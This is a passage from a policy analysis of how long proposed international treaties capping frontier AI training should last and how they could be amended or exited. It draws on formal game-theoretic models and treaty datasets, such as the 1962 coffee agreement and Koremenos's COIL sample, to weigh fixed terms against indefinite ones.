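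Scholefield and colleagues would have AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set and revise the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and add other measures if they wished. Crossing the threshold would trigger an audit instead of a ban, and states would have to pause the development of any model that the institutes found unacceptably risky. If the threshold were too high, some dangerous models would escape the audits. The recommendations include no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues noted in early 2025 that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together performed similar functions.

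Finke's proposal includes a procedure for raising the cap but none for lowering it. To lower it, the parties would have to amend the agreement or wait for the end of the term, by which time the cap would be much looser. Finke suggests that limits based directly on capability, such as a ban on systems that can replicate themselves without help, might not need conditions for relaxing them. No one can yet define such capabilities well enough to prevent evasion. The campaign group PauseAI, which would allow developers to deploy only models without dangerous capabilities, expects that its list of those capabilities may also have to change.

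### Amending the rest of the agreement

Scher and colleagues define an amendment as a change to the purposes of the articles or to how the agreement is governed. An amendment takes effect for every party as soon as the members of the Executive Council agree. Other states may recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. This replaces the usual rule that an amendment does not bind a state that rejects it.

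If India joined, and the United States and China later agreed to give inspectors wider powers, India would have to accept the new inspections or withdraw and give up its large groups of AI chips. The rule is meant to let the agreement adapt faster by requiring fewer states to approve a change. The Council could admit India as a member, but every new member would also have a veto.

The book's draft lets any party propose an amendment. A third of the parties must support considering it, and it passes only if none votes against it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Under this silence procedure, a government can't block an amendment by doing nothing, as it can under the Council of Europe's AI convention, but a single open objection is still enough.

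Both drafts provide for a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues say the interval may have to be shorter because AI changes quickly. Under their agreement, all parties would be invited to the conference, but the Council would still make the decisions. Neither conference could let the agreement lapse.

An agreement can also grow through a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and institutions, then add specific duties in later treaties called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report that Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who favour this model for AI, recommend listing possible protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them. Unlike an expiry date, which presses states to decide whether to keep existing rules, these timelines press them to add new ones.

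### Withdrawal and the length of notice

The strictest withdrawal clause appears in both Scher and colleagues' draft and the book's draft. A state may leave only because of extraordinary events and must give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must move its advanced chip-making equipment and any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100s to places that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. After that year, other states could still take "protective actions", ranging from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes, if they had credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence.

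The drafters chose a twelve-month withdrawal period to give inspectors time to certify that the departing state could no longer build dangerous AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year, but the drafters found no real precedent for making a state give up its equipment. Their main worry is that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. They also note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the non-proliferation treaty. States that wanted stronger guarantees could fit data centres with switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, make chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing a licence, or put important data centres in third countries.

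Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal. This is meant to let the parties leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement that was previously far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for the largest data centres, which use about a gigawatt of power, was twelve months. The fastest completed construction of any frontier data centre took about four, and Finke chose the shorter figure. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010, so it is fairly short but not unusual.

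Finke's notice period is short so that a party can respond quickly to an outsider, while the twelve months in the MIRI agreement protect the states that remain. The disagreement is largely over whether the parties can stop outsiders. Finke assumes that they cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power. Scher and colleagues would deny outsiders advanced chips and, as a last resort, attack their facilities. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. In a five-year agreement, that would leave a party with hardly any lawful way out before the term ended.

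Four months' notice also depends on a high cap, which Finke assumes to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so about 120 could do it in 100 days. They would cost less than $4 million at their 2025 price, and an outsider would not need to build a large data centre for them. With a cap that low, four months' notice might come too late for Finke's purpose. Finke acknowledges that construction times could be shorter if the agreement restricted smaller facilities.

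Miotti and Wasil require six months' notice of withdrawal but do not explain the figure. A departing state would have to describe the extraordinary events that led to its decision, which Scher and colleagues do not require, but it could keep its chips. Scholefield and colleagues make no recommendation on withdrawal, the term or amendments. A treaty with the same gaps would have no end date, and the restrictive default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would govern withdrawal.

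The table compares the terms of the five proposals. The default rule is what happens to the agreement as a whole if the parties make no decision.

| Proposal | Term | Default rule | Who changes the numbers | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Continues | Technical Body, subject to a veto by the United States or China | 12 months, and the state gives up its larger groups of chips |
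| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Unlimited | Continues | Technical staff, with a majority of a 15-member Council | 12 months, and the state gives up its larger groups of chips |
| Finke | 5 years, plus 2 if the parties agree | Lapses | New organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap, and the parties must accept them; no procedure for lowering it | 4 months |
| Miotti and Wasil | Not stated, so no end date | Continues | A future agency; until then, the parties review the cap every year without a voting rule | 6 months, with a statement of reasons |
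| Scholefield and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | AI safety institutes | Not stated |

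## Formal models of when a fixed term helps or harms cooperation

Finke proposes a five-year term, and Scher and colleagues propose an unlimited one. They make different guesses about how governments behave as an end date approaches. Economists and political scientists have modelled that behaviour for coffee, climate and trade treaties. These models reduce a treaty to a few choices and payoffs, so a reader can see which assumption produces which result. A fixed term helps cooperation in some of the models and harms it in others.

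### A fixed term as insurance

The main argument for a fixed term starts from uncertainty about who will benefit. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models two states that both expect to gain from an agreement but can learn only by experience how the gains will be divided. If the agreement had no end date, a state that gained little would have to accept the result or break the agreement. A fixed term sets a date for renegotiating the division, so states can join with less fear of a bad bargain and have less reason to break the agreement.

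The simplest version of the model has two periods. The states choose between one agreement covering both periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. Koremenos assumes that they are risk averse, meaning they prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average gain. In the model, a treaty that provides for every contingency is too burdensome to write, and states lose something by renegotiating or breaking an agreement.

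A stripped-down calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that events shift the gains from one state to the other by an amount with variance σ², and let ρ measure how strongly the states dislike risk. Bearing the risk through the second period costs each state ρσ²/2. If renegotiation costs k and removes the risk, it is worthwhile when ρσ²/2 is greater than k. In practice the parties may struggle to tell the effects of the agreement from those of unrelated events, which Koremenos calls noise. If the noise has variance ν², they learn only part of what they need to know, and the condition becomes:

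ρσ²/2 × σ²/(σ² + ν²) > k

With σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.5, removing the risk is worth 1, so the states would accept a renegotiation cost of 0.7. If the noise is as large as the uncertainty (ν² = 4), renegotiation is worth only 0.5, which is less than it costs, and they should sign the longer agreement. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) also predicted that states use fixed terms more when they are more risk averse and less when the terms are costly, and found support for these predictions in a random sample of treaties.

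When Koremenos extends the model to an infinite number of periods, the states can follow one fixed term with an agreement of indefinite duration, because they no longer need the end date once they know how the agreement works. The 2001 article's example is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Some governments feared it would obstruct European integration, but experience showed that the fear was groundless.

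Noise would be a serious problem for an AI agreement. Governments would see the lost business and slower research under a cap, but a year without a catastrophe could mean either that the cap was working or that the danger was small all along. They would enter a renegotiation knowing much more about the cap's drawbacks than its benefits, which would favour loosening it.

### The coffee agreement of 1962

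The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised and steadied the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota, which the importing countries helped to enforce. The quotas also determined how many votes each exporter had. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to claim more. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the dispute could not have been settled if the shares had been permanent. The exporters could accept shares that lasted five years.

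The parties redivided the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first agreement and the last. Koremenos therefore judges durability by the whole series of agreements rather than by how long any one of them lasted. The United States would probably not have joined an indefinite agreement either. It set aside its free-market principles because it feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin Latin American economies during the Cold War, which gave it a reason to help temporarily.

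The end date gave African producers leverage, as the text of the agreement shows (United Nations 1963). The agreement ran for five full coffee years and then lapsed unless its Council voted to extend or renegotiate it. Amending it during the term required acceptance by exporting countries with at least 85% of the exporters' votes. Brazil had almost two-fifths of the quota, so it could almost certainly block an amendment alone and keep its share. But if Brazil had blocked a deal at the end of the term, it would have been left with no agreement. The Council approved a successor on 19 February 1968, according to the United Nations, before the old agreement's expiry on 30 September, the date given in a World Bank staff study.

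Two other provisions complicate the lesson. After September 1963, any party could leave the coffee agreement on 90 days' notice, so an unhappy member did not have to wait for the end date. The Council could also raise or lower total exports during the term. When frost and drought cut Brazil's output sharply in 1963, members raised the export quotas and prices fell back, as a senior State Department official told the Senate Finance Committee. The parties handled the supply shock with a technical adjustment and left the more divisive question of shares to the renegotiation.

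The quota system ended in 1989. Koremenos regards this as a success, because prices had stabilised and the Cold War, which had motivated the United States, was over. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, also think the agreement adapted to change, but conclude that it failed because some countries stayed out and the members had conflicting aims. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the agreement had held prices 75% above the level of ordinary competition among exporters, and that its end explains four-fifths of the later fall in prices.

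Learning can also end an agreement. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model two parties that can leave at any time. The agreement favours one of them, but neither knows which until disputes arise. A party leaves once it is convinced enough that it is the loser, which may be earlier or later than would be best for the two together. Vague terms slow this learning and make the agreement last longer. A compute cap is precise, so each government would soon learn how much it was giving up under the cap.

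### How an end date affects the years before it

In Koremenos's model, the renegotiation always takes place. If the renegotiation might fail, the end date can weaken the treaty long before that date arrives. The usual model of this effect is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Two states decide each year whether to observe a cap or breach it. Each receives 3 if both observe it and 1 if both breach. If only one breaches, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. The numbers are arbitrary, but they are ordered so that in any single year a state does better by breaching, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to a race. The yearly discount factor, δ, is 0.95, so a payoff next year is worth 0.95 as much as the same payoff now. After a breach, or if the parties do not renew the treaty, both states breach in every later year.

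If the treaty has no end date, complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), or 60. A breach brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + 19 = 24. Both states therefore comply, as they would with any discount factor of at least ½. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) derives the same threshold for a climate treaty whose members choose their best joint level of emission cuts and abandon cooperation after any breach.

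Suppose the treaty is certain to end after five years. In the fifth year, neither state has future cooperation to lose by breaching, so both breach. Both foresee this in the fourth year, so they breach then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both states breach from the first year.

A chance of renewal can prevent this. Let the term last n years and let p be the probability of renewal each time a term ends. While the treaty lasts, each state receives 2 a year more than it would in a race. Over one term these extra payoffs are worth 2A, where A = (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). If W is the value of starting a new term, over and above the value of racing forever, then:

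W = 2A + δⁿpW, so W = 2A/(1 − δⁿp)

In the last year of a term, a breach brings an immediate gain of 2 (5 instead of 3) and forfeits the chance of another term, which is worth δpW. A state complies if δpW is at least 2. Substituting for W and solving for p gives:

p ≥ 1/(δA + δⁿ)

For one-year terms, A is 1 and the states need a renewal chance of 1/(0.95 + 0.95), or about 53%. For five-year terms, A is 4.52 and they need 1/(4.30 + 0.77), or about 20%. Longer terms make compliance easier because each renewal secures more years of cooperation. If the renewal chance is below the threshold, both states breach in the final year, and the treaty unravels from the start, as it does when the end is certain. Real governments may not reason that far ahead, but the last year or two is at risk even if they don't.

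These figures assume that the other parties detect every breach. Harstad's chapter also considers the case where they detect a breach only with some probability. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the required renewal chance in this example rises to about 70% for one-year terms and 34% for five-year terms.

The temptation to breach an AI cap would probably grow, because secret training runs would become more powerful and easier to hide. If the gain from a breach in the last year of the term is g instead of the constant 2, the condition becomes p ≥ g/(2δA + gδⁿ). The table gives the renewal chance the states need if the gain stays at 2, if it rises by 1 each year, and if it doubles each year. In the last two cases, the states bring the gain back to 2 at each renewal by tightening the cap and inspections.

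| Length of term | Gain stays at 2 | Gain rises by 1 a year | Gain doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 years | 36% | 47% | 55% |
| 3 years | 28% | 45% | 65% |
| 5 years | 20% | 45% | 96% |
| 10 years | 12% | 50% | Compliance fails even if renewal is certain |

The advantage of a long term mostly disappears when the gain from cheating rises steadily, and it reverses when the gain doubles every year, because the treaty goes too long without an update. Indefinite duration does not help if nobody updates the treaty. All future cooperation is worth at most 38 (2 × 0.95/0.05), and a gain that doubles every year exceeds this in the sixth year. Both states can foresee this, so an indefinite treaty unravels too. If the parties instead adjusted an indefinite treaty every year to keep the gain at 2, they would comply without any renewal.

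If more capable AI also made an unrestrained race more dangerous, that could offset the growing temptation to breach, because the payoff from mutual breach would fall below 1 and the states would have more to lose. The outcome would then depend on whether governments believed in the danger as firmly as in the gain from breaching.

States can also prepare for the end of a treaty without breaking it, as Finke expects developers to do. Suppose preparing lowers a state's payoff by 0.5 in the final year and gives it an advantage worth 3 if the treaty lapses. Preparing is then worthwhile when 0.95 × 3 × (1 − p) exceeds 0.5, which means when p, the chance of renewal, is below about 82%. Under a five-year term in the basic example, a state would not breach unless that chance fell below 20%, so it would start to prepare while renewal still looked fairly likely. Both states would prepare, so neither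 would gain an advantage, and their stockpiles would make a lapse more attractive.

A withdrawal clause creates the same problem as a fixed term, on a smaller scale. Once a state gives twelve months' notice, everyone knows its obligations will end in a year, so fear of losing future cooperation no longer restrains it. Inspections and penalties have to deter violations during the notice period.

### When a coming negotiation discourages investment

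Governments also respond to an expected negotiation in less obvious ways. In a model that Harstad published in 2012 and has since extended, n countries emit greenhouse gases and invest in green technology. A treaty caps their emissions but leaves investment to each country. Each country's energy use is y = g + R, where g is its emissions and R is its green capacity.

A country that has already invested in clean technology can cut its emissions cheaply, so when the parties negotiate new caps, the others can press it to accept a lower one. A country that has invested little can demand a higher cap. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions argued that Denmark had a built-in advantage because it relied more on renewable energy. Countries that foresee this pressure invest less before the talks. If there are many countries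 and the technology is expensive and long-lasting, a series of short agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement at all.

Let k be the price of a unit of green technology, q the share of it that survives into the next year, and δ the discount factor. In the middle of a long term, a country's net cost of having one more unit for a year is (1 − δq)k, because the part that survives saves it money later. In the last year before new caps, the net cost is (1 − δq/n)k, because all n countries will share the benefit of the surviving technology through the next negotiation. With δ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the cost is 0.145k in an ordinary year. In the last year, it is about four times as high with two countries and more than six times as high with ten.

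One remedy is to set stricter caps when the term is short, since a strict cap forces countries to invest. Another is a longer term, but the right emission caps become harder to predict the further ahead they apply. Harstad balances the two effects and finds that the best commitment period is finite only if:

σ² > (qk)² × δ(1 − s²)(1 − δs²)(1 − 1/n)²/(bcs²)

Here σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks to the stock of greenhouse gases, and s is the share of the stock that remains from one year to the next. The weight b measures the value of energy, and c measures the damage from the gases. Costly, durable technology raises the right-hand side and favours a longer period. Technological spillovers, where one country's investment benefits others directly, also favour longer periods. In *Legally Binding Environmental Agreements* (Harstad 2016), stronger patent protection shortens the best term.

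If the gases never decayed, s would be 1 and the right-hand side would be zero, so any uncertainty would justify a finite period. Algorithmic progress resembles this case because developers do not forget better training methods. If the parties misjudged the rate of progress, a fixed series of AI caps would therefore become more wrong every year, which is a strong reason to limit how far ahead they set the caps.

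In the 2013 Belfer Center brief *Treaty Design and Duration*, Harstad points out that parties can renegotiate a long-term treaty when they learn something new, so the prospect of new information is not a reason to let it expire. If those talks fail, the existing treaty stays in force, whereas failure after an expiry leaves the parties with nothing. A country that has invested is comfortable with the existing treaty, so the others cannot exploit its investment as they could after an expiry. Harstad adds that trade agreements seldom have end dates although states often renegotiate them, a point also made in another Belfer Center brief.

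In Harstad's model, the best default is stricter than the parties expect to need. Countries that have not invested will be desperate to renegotiate it, which weakens their bargaining position, so they have a reason to invest earlier. An AI cap that tightened automatically whenever talks failed would work the same way. The parties in the model always reach a deal in time and never live under the harsh default, but governments that expected deadlock might refuse to sign an agreement that contained it.

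Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that the threat of a short term can increase participation. In the standard model of climate treaties, at most three countries join, because a country that stays out still benefits from the cuts that others make. More can join if members choose the length of the agreement after they see who has joined. If a country stays out, the rest sign a short agreement and hope that it will join later. They invest little in the meantime, which raises emissions and hurts the outsider too. Harstad's chapter gives one upper limit on the number of members as 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ), where χ compares the cost of technology with the value of energy and exceeds δ. With δ = 0.95, up to six countries join if χ is 1.5, and up to fifteen if it is 1.1. A second limit applies mainly when technology is cheap, because members then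 need it too much to give up a long agreement for the sake of one more country, so the threat no longer works.

### Which AI investments fit the climate model

Verification technology fits the model best. Stricter inspections would be less of a burden for a state that had fitted its data centres with monitoring equipment, so the others could ask it to accept them first. Similarly, a lower cap would hurt a state less if it had helped its workers and companies adjust to slower AI development. If renewal were two years away, a state would therefore have a reason to delay either investment. Alignment research fits the model only in part. Its results can spread to other countries, so governments would underinvest in it even under a long treaty, and an approaching renewal could make this worse.

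Chips, data centres and secret training methods improve a state's prospects if talks fail. They therefore strengthen its bargaining position, and a coming negotiation encourages states to acquire more of them. As an agreement's expiry date approaches, states would spend too little on what makes restraint easier and too much on what would help them win a race. Both effects count against frequent expiry.

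Research on more efficient training is a more serious problem for applying Harstad's model to AI. It replaces computation much as windmills replace coal, so a strict cap on computation would encourage it. In Harstad's model, a strict cap is meant to encourage substitutes, because only emissions do harm. With AI, the danger comes from the capability that a developer reaches, so tightening the cap would speed up the progress that makes it obsolete. A treaty that followed Harstad's advice would also have to restrict this research, as Scher and colleagues propose, or account for its effects when setting the cap.

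### Why a rising state avoids costly exit

In the models so far, states do not know in advance who will benefit from a renegotiation. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, considers a state that expects to grow stronger. A treaty that is hard to leave would deny this state the better terms it could get later, so it will ask for either a larger share of the benefits now or easier exit, through a withdrawal clause, a sunset clause or a less binding legal form.

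Suppose that a treaty produces gains of 100 a year and that states divide them according to their power. The rising state would receive 40 a year today and 60 a year after five years. With the same discount factor of 0.95, five years at 40 followed by 60 forever are worth as much as a constant 55.5 a year. The rising state would therefore prefer a five-year term to an indefinite treaty that fixed its share below 55.5. In general, if its share is a now and will be b after n years, it will accept an indefinite treaty only if its share from the start is at least (1 − δⁿ)a + δⁿb.

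To persuade a rising state to give up easy exit, the other state can offer it a larger share of the benefits or an end date. Applying the same compute cap to every state leaves little to share out, so negotiators of an AI treaty might find the end date easier to offer. They could also offer unequal caps, access to chips or help with civilian uses of AI. China may expect to catch up with the United States, while American officials may expect their lead to grow. If both governments thought they were rising, each would want easy exit and neither would see a reason to compensate the other for giving it up.

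Meyer's argument may also explain why weak agreements often become stricter over time, since a state has less reason to keep its options open once its power has stopped growing. *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) uses the coffee agreement to study cases where states expect power to shift but cannot predict which side will gain. Both sides can then value renegotiation as insurance. When everyone can foresee who will gain, only the rising state wants to renegotiate.

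### Where the models disagree

The table lists what an end date does in each model and the assumption most responsible for the result.

| Model | Effect of an end date | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Koremenos | Insures states against a bad division of the gains | Renegotiation takes place, and states cannot improve their position beforehand |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Weakens compliance before the date | Renewal may fail, and cooperation then ends forever |
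| Harstad | Discourages investment that others can exploit | States keep to the caps, but the treaty does not control investment |
| Battaglini and Harstad | Can deter countries from staying out | Low investment by members also hurts outsiders |
| Meyer | Persuades a rising state to join | Power determines shares, and states foresee how it will change |

Koremenos and Harstad disagree about renegotiation because their models let states do different things before it. In Koremenos's model, states only observe how events turn out, while in Harstad's they can change the outcome of the talks by investing less. Coffee is close to Koremenos's model because no state could cause a frost in Brazil, though growers could plant more trees to support a claim to a larger quota. AI is much closer to Harstad's, since a government or company can add a great deal of computing power within a year.

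The models also conflict on how strict a short agreement should be. Harstad favors tighter caps when the term is short. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a working paper on trade policy, reaches nearly the opposite result for agreements that a state may abandon. In its model, uncertainty about future domestic politics makes exit possible, and the depth of the agreement affects the chance of exit, so the parties should begin with less cooperation than they would otherwise choose. Harstad's result depends on states keeping to their caps during the term, which is doubtful even for climate treaties, since Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in 2011 after finding its commitment costly. A strict five-year AI cap would need strong inspections to work as Harstad's model requires.

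In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice between a short and a long term depends on the chance of renewal, which the other models leave out. If renewal is nearly certain, an end date does little damage to compliance, and the parties get the insurance that Koremenos describes. If renewal is doubtful, compliance suffers and the parties also lose the insurance, because a state that fears a bad bargain gains nothing from talks that collapse. How much harm the doubt does depends on what rule applies if talks fail. Renegotiating the numerical limits every five years can provide most of the insurance if the old cap, or a stricter one, stays in force when talks fail.

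An AI agreement would break some assumptions that all these models share, including that the parties can try again after a failure. Coffee exporters could sign a new agreement after prices had fallen, and countries can lower emissions after a bad decade. But if one state gained a decisive lead in AI during a lapse, it might have no reason to accept limits again, and if a lapse led to a catastrophe, there might be no further talks. A lapse could therefore do far more harm than in any of the examples.

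The threat to end cooperation after a breach also works only if the victim can respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that suffers a breach can start racing the following year. Under an AI treaty, it might learn of a secret training run only after it had succeeded, or it might have given up the chips it needed to catch up. If a single successful breach were worth more than 38 in the example, no term length or chance of renewal would make compliance worthwhile, and the treaty would depend on detecting a run before it finished.

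Koremenos assumes that the parties begin with the same beliefs about what they do not know. Governments already disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and noisy evidence would let each side keep its opinion. Her 2001 model also assumes that experience resolves the uncertainty once, after which the parties can make the agreement permanent. With AI, each new generation of systems would bring new uncertainty. Repeated renegotiation therefore suits AI better than one trial period followed by permanent terms, whether or not the treaty expires between renegotiations.

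Finally, each government in these models acts as a single decision-maker. In Harstad's work, countries choose their investment directly and aim to benefit their own people. In the United States, however, private companies decide how many chips to buy, and they lobby the government that will negotiate the renewal. These companies would bear little of the damage if the treaty ended, so they might prepare for its expiry and work to bring it about even while their government wanted the treaty to continue.

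## Statistical studies of how long treaties are made to last

The formal models differ in their assumptions about how states behave as an end date approaches. Large samples of treaties show how often negotiators choose an end date and under what conditions, but much less about what happened afterwards, because researchers mostly coded the treaty texts.

### The Continent of International Law

Koremenos modelled a fixed term as a kind of insurance and built a dataset, the Continent of International Law (COIL), to test the idea. It contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, more than two-thirds of them from 1970 to 1999. They come from the United Nations Treaty Series, which publishes the agreements that UN members have to register with the organisation. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper that shares its title with a later book, describes how she chose them.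 She listed the agreements under headings such as "Finance", "Environment", "Human rights" and "Disarmament", put each list in random order, and checked every agreement against rules. The rules excluded agreements that only set up further negotiations, agreements between one state and an international organisation, and texts too vague for anyone to judge whether a party had complied.

At least two coders read each agreement independently and answered more than 500 questions about its provisions, including those on duration, extension, amendment and withdrawal. On average they disagreed on about 4% of the quantitative questions. Other coders used the agreement's aims and historical background to judge what problem the states had been trying to solve. Koremenos separated the two groups because a coder who knew that an agreement had an end date might conclude from this that its parties had been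 uncertain about the future. The separation was incomplete because she helped judge the problems and also settled disagreements about the provisions.

One agreement in the sample is a 1974 treaty between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Øresund, the strait between them. The coders found uncertainty about the state of the world, because neither government knew how much pollution the water could absorb before the damage became permanent. They found uncertainty about behaviour, because neither could see with the naked eye how much wastewater the other was discharging. They also found an enforcement problem, meaning that a party could gain by cheating while the other complied. A cap on AI training would have all three problems.

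The working paper covers an early version of the sample with 145 agreements, 71 of them economic and 24 or 25 from each of the other areas. The table shows how often the coders found each problem.

| Issue area | Uncertainty about the state of the world | Uncertainty about behaviour | Enforcement problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 80% | 1% | 29% |
| Environment | 48% | 28% | 20% |
| Human rights | 43% | 52% | 30% |
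| Security | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| All areas | 66% | 15% | 27% |

The coders could record high uncertainty about the state of the world only if they argued that events could greatly change how the parties shared the gains, or that nobody could know how the agreement would work in practice. In the full sample, 60% of agreements met this standard.

### How common end dates are

Most agreements in the full sample have an end date. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental agreements have one. The book's overview of these results gives no figure for security agreements, the area closest to a cap on frontier AI. Even with such a figure, a small sample would leave a wide margin of error. If half of the 25 security agreements in the early version had an end date, for example, the margin would be about 20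 percentage points either way.

Koremenos contrasts these shares with the common view in international relations that states make their commitments credible by tying their own hands. But the dataset's counting rules increase the share of finite agreements. An extended agreement still counts once, while a renegotiated one counts as new. If one arrangement lasted 25 years under a treaty without an end date and another lasted 25 years under a five-year agreement renegotiated four times, the Treaty Series would hold one text for the first and five for the second. A random draw from these texts would pick a finite agreement 83% of the time, although only half of the arrangements used end dates. Renegotiating coffee quotas produced four agreements between 1962 and 1983.

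Economic agreements also made up almost half of the early sample, and many of them cover a transaction that naturally ends, such as a government's sale of surplus cotton on credit. The overall share of agreements with an end date is therefore a poor guide to what is normal for a treaty that restrains military or technological competition. The environmental figure is probably more useful, since environmental treaties often restrain an activity that each party would like to continue. States gave those treaties an end date about half the time.

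### Uncertainty and the choice of an end date

Koremenos tested her model on the dataset in 2005, and the results supported its main prediction that states use finite terms more often when the future is more uncertain. In a 2019 essay, she calls the effects that researchers have estimated from the dataset "impressive" but does not give their size, which matters for applying the result to AI.

Comparing economic and environmental agreements gives a very rough idea of how much uncertainty affects the use of end dates. High uncertainty was 32 percentage points more common in the economic agreements, and finite terms were about 30 points more common. If nothing else distinguished the two areas, high uncertainty would raise the probability of an end date by more than 90 points. This is implausibly large, so other differences, including the one-off nature of many economic deals, must explain much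 of the gap in finite terms. The comparison also mixes the early sample with the full one. The direction of the effect is the same as in Koremenos, but the comparison does not give a usable estimate of its size.

An AI cap would clearly meet the coders' standard for high uncertainty, because nobody knows which country would lose most from it or how soon better training methods would make it ineffective. If negotiators behaved as they usually have, they would tend to choose an end date. But that tendency is only evidence of what negotiators prefer, and an end date that reassures governments when they sign may still weaken the agreement as the date approaches.

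In *Design in Context* (2014), Copelovitch and Putnam questioned whether uncertainty explains as much as Koremenos thought. They argued that her theory leaves out institutional context, meaning the same states' existing and past agreements. If states design agreements deliberately, they should learn from designs that worked. Copelovitch and Putnam tested this for limits on duration, exit clauses and dispute settlement procedures, and found that earlier agreements between the partners matter.

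The United States and Taiwan, for example, concluded four agreements on American farm exports between 1957 and 1967. By the fourth, both governments knew this form of agreement worked, so they may have set an end date as much out of habit as out of doubt about the cotton market. An analysis that ignored the first three agreements could mistake the effect of repetition for an effect of uncertainty.

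This objection matters for AI because the United States and China have never jointly limited frontier AI. Most pairs of states in the sample had probably dealt with each other before on a similar subject, or could at least have copied another pair's treaty. American and Chinese negotiators would have no successful design of their own to copy and no evidence of how the other side behaves under such limits. Other states' responses to uncertainty may therefore be a weak guide to what these two would choose.

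### Time spent at the negotiating table

An end date also seems to make an agreement quicker to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) uses a random sample of agreements from several areas and finds that those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. The proposed reason is that governments bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. In the 2009 working paper, Koremenos summarises a related argument by the political scientist James Fearon that the prospect of dealing with each other for a long time discourages governments from cheating but makes an agreement harder to reach, because more depends on the initial terms.

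The correlation may overstate the effect, because some of the difference in speed may come from the subject and the number of parties. A sale of surplus crops is simple to negotiate and naturally temporary, while a human rights convention with dozens of parties is slow to negotiate and usually permanent.

If a shorter term does speed up negotiation somewhat, that favors a short first agreement on AI. Suppose that a permanent cap would take two years to negotiate and a five-year cap one year. During the additional year, developers could train models of any size, and on Ho's best guess the computation needed for a given capability would fall tenfold. The advantage is smaller for later agreements. Covering twenty years with five-year agreements would take four years of negotiation instead of two, but an existing cap would be in force during the later talks if they began early enough. The parties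 could therefore sign a short agreement first and negotiate a permanent one while it was in force.

### Whether a treaty that ends has failed

A second dispute concerns how to measure a treaty's durability. In American law, a treaty in the narrow sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The president can make an executive agreement alone or with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, asked whether treaties are the firmer commitment. Nyarko studied agreements from 1982 to 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the official list of American agreements, and used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate how likely each kind of agreement was to drop off the list in a given year. Treaties lasted longer, even after Nyarko accounted for the president in office, the subject,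 the partner country and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress.

Koremenos replied that the analysis omits the most important variable, how long the parties intended the agreement to last. Suppose the United States signs 100 executive agreements that run for five years and 100 treaties with no end date. Six years later, all the executive agreements have ended and 95 of the treaties are still in force. Survival analysis would show that treaties are far more durable, although every executive agreement ran its full term and the other party may have kept every promise in it. This method would also count the four farm export agreements with Taiwan as four endings, although the two governments went on trading and changed the products and quantities between agreements, dropping tobacco and tallow from some of them.

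To support the objection, Koremenos examined the 76 agreements in COIL that include the United States. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to involve high uncertainty and to have an end date, and the differences were too large to be likely by chance. The comparison shows that Nyarko left out something important, but finding how much of Nyarko's result would remain if the planned term were included would require rerunning the survival analysis.

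Koremenos is right that a planned ending is different from a broken promise, since a treaty may end because it has achieved its purpose. But she judges durability by the whole series of agreements, and that standard is too generous for an AI cap. If the two powers let a cap lapse in 2032 and signed a new one in 2034, a historian could describe one long period of cooperation with a short interruption. During that interruption, a developer could complete two training runs in a row, even if each took nine months, and nobody could undo them.

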